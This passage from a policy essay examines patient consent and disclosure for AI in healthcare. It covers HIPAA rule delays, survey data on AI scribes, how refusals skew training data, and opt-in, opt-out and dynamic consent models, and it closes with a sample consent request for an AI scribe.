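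HHS planned to finish the rule in May 2026. It has moved the date to July 2027 and changed the rule's status from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). These dates are projections. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) thinks the most likely outcome is a substantially revised rule in July 2027, and considers a longer delay or abandonment unlikely.

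HHS received nearly 5,000 comments, as Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reported, and cost was the main complaint. HHS estimated that the overhaul would cost $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four, or $33 billion in all. Critics say this would take money from patient care, especially at small and rural hospitals that barely break even. Security specialists told HHS that it had underestimated the work of testing, and life insurers objected to renegotiating every supplier contract.

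In *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), the EHR Association, which represents makers of record software, raises a narrower objection. HHS would require encryption to "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any, so each hospital would have to guess which standards apply. HHS could fix this by citing existing federal guidelines.

The total cost is not large for the industry, since Americans spend more than $5 trillion a year on health care. Rural hospitals have a stronger objection, because a hospital with 25 beds needs much the same expertise as one with 500. That is a good reason to give small hospitals money or more time, but not to exempt companies like Serviceaide, which can spread the cost across many clients.

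A stricter rule might not have changed Serviceaide's duty to protect the data, since leaving patient records open to anyone already seemed to violate the existing rule. But it would have required the company to confirm its safeguards to Catholic Health each year, and someone might have found the mistake while checking. Penalties under the present rule are often too small to prompt such checks. According to BankInfoSecurity, HHS fined the claims processor Inmediata $250,000 for exposing 1.6 million patients' data on the web, or about 16 cents per patient.

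On 19 November 2026, HHS published final changes to the Privacy Rule that strengthen patients' right to their records and ease sharing for coordinated care (Hellman, 2026, *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*). Hospitals will have 15 days to answer a patient's request and must transfer records to personal health apps for free (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). Patients waited almost six years for these changes, and they are worth having, but more records will now go to more companies before the stronger Security Rule requirements exist.

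### Can a patient accept a risk she cannot inspect?

Patients routinely accept such risks. They don't inspect the anaesthetic machine before an operation, but they can reasonably go ahead because a regulator has cleared it, the hospital's engineers test it, and the hospital is accountable if it fails.

HHS does not certify the AI suppliers that read health records, and a hospital can largely rely on a supplier's written assurances without examining its systems. After a breach, a patient may not be told for half a year and may receive $50. Even the hospital may not know basic facts such as whether a database needs a password, so a patient who signs a form accepting "the risk of unauthorised access" has no way to judge that risk, and her signature would mainly help the hospital's lawyers.

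The risk is small for any one patient, and refusing all outside suppliers would make her care worse. Catholic Health could hardly have run a separate IT support system for patients who objected to Serviceaide. Asking for consent to a service like that is pointless, so the hospital should carry the risk by checking the supplier and paying for the harm if the supplier fails. It can also publish a list of the companies that hold patients' records, showing what each one holds and when it must delete the data.

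The risk isn't small for everyone, however. If a database leaks the address of a woman who has moved to escape a violent husband, credit monitoring will not help her. She cannot assess Serviceaide's security any better than other patients can, but unlike the hospital, she knows how much a leak would harm her. The hospital should ask patients whether they have a reason to keep an address or diagnosis from outside companies, and its systems should be able to withhold that field without disrupting the rest of their care.

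## What patients choose when asked, and when they should be asked

Patients who can't judge a supplier's security may still have firm views on whether it should have their records. In surveys, most people want to know when a doctor uses AI, and many would refuse some uses of their data. The number who refuse seems to depend on how much the hospital tells them and whether it treats silence as consent.

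### Do patients know when a doctor uses AI?

In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults whether, to the best of their knowledge, any doctor or other provider had ever used AI as part of their care. Only 16% said yes, 37% said no and 46% were not sure. By contrast, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), run at the start of the year, gave a headline figure of 81% for AI use among doctors.

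The gap is smaller than it looks, because the surveys measured different things. The doctors' figure combines the 72% who used at least one of 17 listed tools with another 9% who weren't sure which tools their practice offered. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care, which a doctor can do without entering patient information. Only 28% used AI for visit notes, charts or billing codes. Pew asked people about their own care, so a patient whose doctor had looked up a guideline with a chatbot could reasonably answer no.

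However, hospitals also run AI that no individual doctor chose. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026), a doctor's newsletter, cites federal data showing that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI built into their record systems in 2024. Such a tool can score every patient on a ward without anyone mentioning it to them.

Many patients don't know whether AI is used in their healthcare, and education doesn't help much when they can't see the software. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 46% of people with a high school education or less were unsure, as were 48% of those with a postgraduate degree.

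Pew also asked half of its sample whether a provider should tell them when AI does particular jobs:

| What the AI does | Should tell me | Need not tell me |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses medical scans | 81% | 10% |
| Makes a diagnosis | 81% | 10% |
| Explains lab results | 80% | 11% |
| Takes notes during an appointment | 72% | 18% |
| Orders prescription refills | 64% | 25% |
| Schedules an appointment | 56% | 33% |

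These questions were about telling patients, which is a weaker step than asking their permission. Pew's closest question to permission was about how much say people have over AI in their care. It found that 63% wanted more say and 21% were comfortable with what they had, but "more say" might mean a veto or just a conversation.

Doctors care less about formal rules on patient consent and disclosure. When asked which of seven regulatory steps would increase their trust in AI, they ranked clear liability first and new consent and disclosure requirements last. This ranking doesn't show that they oppose telling patients, because a consent rule wouldn't give them a new reason to trust the software.

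### What happens when patients hear more

The best evidence on disclosure comes from NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York. For *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 patients who had had a visit where an AI scribe was used, and observed and interviewed 18 clinicians who used one. When patients got basic information about the scribe, 84 (81.6%) agreed to it. When they also learned about the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved, 57 (55.3%) agreed. At least 27 people, about a third of those who had said yes, therefore changed their answer.

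The size of the drop is uncertain. With 103 people, the margin of error on the lower figure is about ten points either way. The patients came from a paid research app, their average age was 37 and more than four in five had a college degree, so they may have been unusually alert to privacy. The fuller version also added several facts at once, so it is unclear which of them put people off.

In real clinics, hardly anyone refuses. Lawrence and colleagues cite an evaluation at Kaiser Permanente in California, where patients declined less than 0.5% of the time across more than 2.5 million uses. The standard notice was a sign or a spoken explanation. Part of the difference must be that patients in a clinic trust their doctor and want to get on with the visit. Pressure may also explain part of it. One of the New York doctors asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" Some Kaiser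 therapists also say they can't tell patients how long the supplier keeps recordings, so the low refusal rate there is weak evidence that patients would still agree if they knew.

Almost all patients in the New York study rated three facts as important to their decision: who has access to the recording (98%), where the audio goes (96%) and how the company uses it (96%). Many of the clinicians didn't know the answers. One clinician was uncomfortable to learn from the product team that it would store transcripts for up to a year and study them to improve the technology.

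Patients may agree to a recording and still hold back during it, which a hospital will miss if it counts only refusals. Among the patients, 35% said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health if a scribe were running, 41% about sexual health and 51% about illegal activity.

### Training data and companies

The largest of these surveys on AI training is Canadian. Chandrasekaran, Takale and Moustakas (2025), in *Listening to Patients’ Voices on the Use of AI in Health Care*, analysed the answers of 6,904 people to a national survey from late 2023. Of these, 64.7% were comfortable with scientists using their health data for AI research if they had given informed consent, and 47.4% were comfortable if the data were de-identified but used without their consent. For about one person in six, then, de-identification did not make up for the lack of consent. About a third were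 uncomfortable even with consent.

The question was about scientists, so the answers probably overstate support for companies. Being uncomfortable is also milder than refusing, and opinions may have shifted over three years of rapid AI adoption.

*Perspectives of Black, Latinx, Indigenous, and Asian Communities on Health Data Use*, a smaller American survey of 199 adults, reports that 64.3% were comfortable with developers using their medical information to build AI tools, 83.4% thought they should be compensated and 91% wanted to be notified. Many people who don't object to this use still want to be told about it. I-MED's patients learned of the use of their data only from the press.

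In the New York scribe study, 61 of the 103 patients (59.2%) did not want their data shared with the scribe's supplier, which is the clearest figure on commercial access. Yet 77 were comfortable with their doctor using the tool, so at least 35 must have held both views. Commercial scribes normally send the audio to their supplier, so these patients accepted the tool but objected to how it works. Some may have assumed that it ran on the hospital's own computers.

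In the focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, heart patients worried more about consent when information might go to third parties than when their own care team used it. *Opinions of the UK general public and stroke survivors* (Heseltine-Carp, Thurtson and colleagues, 2025) cites a British government survey in which 20–40% of the public were sceptical of AI in health research, and commercialisation was among their concerns.

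### How refusal skews the data

Suppose 10% of the people who agree to share their records have a certain disease, and 20% of those who refuse have it. A researcher who sees only the records of those who agreed will always find a rate of 10%. The true rate depends on what share refused. If 40% refused, it is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%. If 5% refused, it is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 20% = 10.5%.

The error is the refusal rate multiplied by the difference between the two groups. In a population of 10,000 it works out like this:

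| Share who refuse | People with the disease | Of these, missing from the data | True rate (the data show 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 1,032 | 64 (6%) | 10.3% |
| 5% | 1,050 | 100 (10%) | 10.5% |
| 16% | 1,160 | 320 (28%) | 11.6% |
| 40% | 1,400 | 800 (57%) | 14% |

Collecting more records does not fix this. A database of 60 million people with the same pattern of refusal would still give 10%, and its size would make that wrong figure look more reliable.

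The 3.2% and 16% refusal rates in the table come from *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, a review of 15 studies of health data reuse. An average of 84% of people consented when researchers asked them to opt in, and 96.8% stayed in when they had to object. The second figure comes from a single study of 2,463 people, so the comparison is rough. But a higher rate under opt-out is expected, because people who never answer are excluded under opt-in and included under opt-out.

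Developers can sometimes correct for a skewed sample. If people who refuse are older than those who agree, but otherwise like other people their age, a developer can give more weight to the older patients who did agree. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had to make a similar correction to their own survey. Of 10,130 respondents, only 6,904 answered all the questions on AI, and men made up 53.2% of that group against 48.6% of the whole, so the researchers gave more weight to people who resembled those who had dropped out. Weighting works only for differences that someone has recorded. If people refuse because they are hiding a drug problem that isn't in their record, weighting can't correct for their absence.

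### Who refuses

The example assumes that sicker people refuse more often, but they may not. In the Canadian survey, the odds of being more comfortable with AI research on one's data, with consent, were 7% higher for each extra chronic condition. People with long illnesses may see more to gain from research. If actual refusals followed the same pattern, the data would overstate how common chronic disease is.

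Income and sex made more difference. Compared with middle earners, people with household incomes under C$60,000 had 17% lower odds of greater comfort, and men had 39% higher odds than women. These gaps are modest, but a model trained only on the records of willing people could somewhat underrepresent women and people with lower incomes.

The patients most likely to opt out of AI scribes may be those whose speech the software transcribes least accurately. Physicians Practice (2026), a trade publication, reports higher error rates for African American patients than for white patients. It adds that people from different cultures or disadvantaged groups, or with low literacy, may also have trouble with transcription and are more likely to opt out. If fewer of them agree to be recorded, the supplier has fewer recordings to use to correct the errors.

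Clinicians also decide whether an AI scribe is used. A New York doctor told Lawrence and colleagues that a patient with a heavy accent had asked whether the scribe would understand him. The doctor didn't know, so they went without it. Other clinicians relied on a "gut feeling" about which patients would dislike the tool and never asked them. These patients are missing from the recordings even though they never refused.

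### Asking before each use

Supporters of a specific opt-in want organisations to ask patients before each new use of their data and to treat silence as refusal. Larrauri and colleagues, who want this rule for training AI on therapy conversations, separate three things that companies tend to blur: informed consent of the kind used in clinical trials, legal permission to reuse data without asking, and a click on "I agree". They admit that even a trial's consent form records only that someone disclosed the facts, and that the patient may not have understood them.

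The New York experiment is the best support for this position. A hospital that stops at the brief explanation will record consent from people who would refuse if they knew more. A specific request also gives the organisation a reason to work out how it will use the data, since it has to write this down.

Asking patients about each project can mean too many requests. Finland's permit office issued 114 new permits for reusing health data in 2024. If every project wanted the same woman's record, she would get more than two requests a week and would soon stop reading them. The people who kept answering would be unrepresentative, and the data would skew as in the table. Larrauri and colleagues concede that an opt-in may create barriers for some users. This objection is serious where hundreds of studies share a national database, but it carries little weight when one company wants to build one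 product from its own customers' messages.

### Asking once, or letting people change their answers

Under broad consent, patients are asked once, and researchers can plan around the answer. One of the heart patients compared it to a clinic's waiver that opened the clinic's data to research, and called the waiver "honest and innovative". But a general release may later cover a use the patient would have refused, as Matt Dinerstein's did at the University of Chicago.

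Dynamic consent tries to fix this by letting patients change their choices. *Dynamic Consent*, an early proposal, describes a website that stores each person's current and past choices. The software attaches those choices to the person's samples and data as electronic tags, so researchers can see at once what they may use.

Australian Genomics, a research programme, offers a platform called CTRL as a supplement to paper consent forms. Participants hear about it when they enrol in person and can then choose to register on their own. *‘CTRL’* acknowledges that some will be satisfied with the paper form. Another Australian project, which screened couples for genes that could cause disease in their children, asked them ten questions about future research. They could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" and edit their replies at any time. According to *Individuals’ preferences for future biological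 sample and genomic data sharing*, the researchers counted how many people opened the page and left without changing anything. Every such platform should publish that number, because settings give patients no more control than a form if nobody opens them.

CHRIS, a population study in northern Italy, has used dynamic consent for ten years. After about six months, the team replaced the spoken introduction with a film, and staff thought people understood the study better after the change (*Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*).

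MD Anderson, a large cancer centre in Houston, is the best-known hospital to back the idea. In June 2025 it announced that it would develop a consent platform with HealthEx, a start-up (MD Anderson, 2025). HealthEx's software uses AI to read long consent forms and turn them into rules about who may use which data. The company also wants to offer choices other than yes and no, such as asking to talk to someone first, according to Fierce Healthcare's *MD Anderson, HealthEx ink strategic collaboration to develop AI tools*.

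The announcement referred to "future implementation", and there seem to be no published results on how many patients have used the platform or what they chose. MD Anderson has a financial interest in HealthEx, which also advertises that its technology can open up data licensing deals. A hospital that earns money when patients agree should let someone else check how it words the question. By July 2026, HealthEx was also offering a wallet that lets people share their own records with consumer AI tools and withdraw access later, according to the website of CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare.

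*Insights From the Development of a Dynamic Consent Platform*, an Australian study, found that people welcomed dynamic consent if they kept control of their data, the public benefited, their privacy was safe and they heard what came of the research. It also notes that the platform's effectiveness depends on people's willingness to use it. A patient who never logs in has in practice given broad consent. In the Canadian survey, people with poorer digital skills were less comfortable with AI research on their data, and they are probably also the least likely to find and change a consent setting. A hospital could protect them by keeping commercial uses of their data switched off until they opt in.

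### Using data unless patients object

The argument for an opt-out starts from what patients owe each other. In 2013, the bioethicist Ruth Faden and colleagues proposed an ethical framework for health systems that learn from the routine care they provide. Most of its obligations fall on clinicians and institutions, but one falls on patients, who should help improve care. Every patient's treatment depends on what doctors learned from earlier patients, so someone who accepts treatment but withholds her record benefits from other patients' contributions without making her own.

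People can have a duty of this kind and still have a right to opt out. Many people think citizens have a duty to vote but should not be forced to. The table on skewed data also supports this right, since an opt-out lets people leave but loses few records.

The duty is strongly disputed, though, and it is owed to other patients. It is easy to see how it would cover a hospital studying its own infections, but much harder to see how it would cover a company that will sell the result at a price some of those patients can't afford. People who have had poor care, or none, also owe less in return.

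An opt-out also works only for people who know about it, and nearly half of Americans can't say whether AI has been used in their care. England's national opt-out didn't stop its patients' records from being used to train Foresight. Researchers can do better by consulting the public before relying on an opt-out. Heseltine-Carp and colleagues did this with stroke survivors, carers and others for a project to predict strokes from the records of 118,736 patients.

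### Telling patients when it matters to them

In a 2025 *JAMA* article, which Ashoo quotes, Stanford law professor Michelle Mello and colleagues proposed that the duty to notify patients about an AI tool should depend on how serious the physical risk is and whether patients have a meaningful opportunity to act on the information.

On this test, a clinic should tell a woman if software helps plan her radiotherapy, because a mistake could injure her and she could ask for a second specialist to check the plan. It does not need to mention the software that books her appointments. A scribe poses little physical risk, but she can easily refuse it, so the second factor favours telling her. This is a sensible way to avoid giving patients too many notices. Doctors have long relied on computer readings of heart tracings and automatic drug-interaction warnings, and few patients would want a form for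 each.

But the test is about *physical* risk, and the main risk of a scribe or a training set is to privacy, so the test suits AI that guides treatment much better than AI that collects data. The second factor is also awkward, because it weakens a hospital's duty to tell patients about a tool if the hospital offers no alternative and so leaves them nothing to decide. And 56% of Americans want to know even about AI used for scheduling, where the physical risk is close to nil, so they evidently have other reasons.

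### Regulating the uses themselves

Zeng and colleagues reviewed broad, dynamic and tiered consent (tiered consent offers patients graduated levels of sharing) and concluded that none resolves the conflict between full disclosure and practicality. They think consent alone is not enough to govern health data. The alternative is to put the duties on whoever holds the data and to ban harmful uses regardless of what the patient signed. The European Health Data Space already forbids using its data for decisions about insurance or jobs.

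This approach protects the people whom consent protects least. It gives the same protection to a patient too ill to read the consent form, a lawyer who can read it, and a man whose alcoholism appears in his sister's record. Patients also seem to expect it. When Lawrence and colleagues asked who should be responsible for a security breach, 77% named the supplier, 17% the hospital and 6% the doctor.

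Rules also have gaps, because legislators have to foresee a harmful use before they can ban it. The European bans, for example, don't clearly cover an insurer that licenses a finished model. Rules also don't help a patient who doesn't want her therapy messages used to build a chatbot, however safe it is. Respecting her requires asking her, even if the rules already protect her. The bans should therefore apply to every use, and organisations should still ask patients when the use is for a product and asking is easy.

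### Refusing AI is different from refusing to share data

Pew asked about AI in people's own care, while the Canadian questions were mostly about research on their data. Patients can want one without the other. A woman may insist that a radiologist read her mammogram without software but be glad for the image to train software that helps others. Another may welcome the software but refuse to let its maker keep the image.

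People who claim a right to refuse AI in their care usually doubt that it is accurate or want a human to decide. In New York, 63% of patients were comfortable with a scribe writing routine notes, 43% with AI helping to plan treatment and 30% with AI helping to diagnose. Patients disagree about whether doctors need their permission to use AI. A heart patient in the American focus groups said, "I could not care less." *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* (Rainey, McFadden and Gill, 2026) reports interviews with seven members of the public and six clinicians in Northern Ireland. Their opinions were divided, and some of the public were content to trust the clinician's decision.

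How far a hospital can honour such a refusal depends on the tool. A doctor can switch off an AI scribe, and a radiologist can read a scan unaided. Exempting one patient from software that monitors every bed for signs of sepsis is much harder, and she could die as a result. An adult may accept that risk, just as she may refuse surgery. But she can't reasonably demand that the hospital keep an AI-free system running for her, because that would take staff time away from other patients. A right to have a person check any important AI decision seems more reasonable than a right to avoid AI altogether.

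Hospitals can more easily let patients refuse the reuse of their data than refuse the software used on the ward. Refusing reuse doesn't change the patient's treatment, and it removes only one record from the data available for reuse. Future patients lose very little unless many people refuse or those who refuse are unusual. Patients therefore have a stronger claim to refuse reuse than to refuse the software, although hospitals often treat the two as one question.

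An AI scribe raises both at once, which is why its consent form needs separate boxes.

### A request for one visit

Lawrence and colleagues recommend asking patients to opt in to AI scribes separately from their general consent to treatment. They want clinics to tell patients about the tool before the visit and again just before it starts, and suggest that clinics might let people agree for routine visits and refuse for mental health visits. The request below follows that advice and could be sent by message or post a few days ahead, so that nobody has to refuse in front of the doctor. The doctor, the company and the time limits are invented, and a clinic should send the request only if every sentence is true of its own supplier.

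> Dr Osei would like to use a computer program to help write up your visit on Tuesday. You can say no to any of these three questions, and your care, appointment and bill will stay the same. **(1)** The program records what everyone in the room says, including anyone who comes with you. The recording goes over the internet to a company called Larkfield, whose software types it out and drafts your notes. Dr Osei corrects the draft before it goes into your record. You can ask her to stop recording at any time. May we record this visit to write your notes? **(2)** Larkfield normally deletes the recording and the typed-out version as soon as Dr Osei signs your notes. We can keep them for 30 days instead, so that you can check them if you think the notes are wrong. During that time, three Larkfield engineers could open them to fix a fault, and a court could order us to hand them over. Would you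 like us to keep them for 30 days? **(3)** Larkfield would like to keep a copy for up to a year and use it to improve the program, which it sells to other clinics. This will not help with your own care, and Larkfield will not pay you. It will take out your name, but someone who knows you might still recognise your voice or your story. If you change your mind, Larkfield will delete its copy and leave it out of later versions of the program, but it can't take it out of versions it has already made. May Larkfield use your recording in this way? If you leave a question blank, we will take that as a no. You can change your answers by calling the clinic or telling Dr Osei on the day.

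Even if the patient has said yes to the first question, the doctor asks again before using the app: "Is it all right if I record today, just for your notes?" If the patient says no, the doctor types the notes instead.
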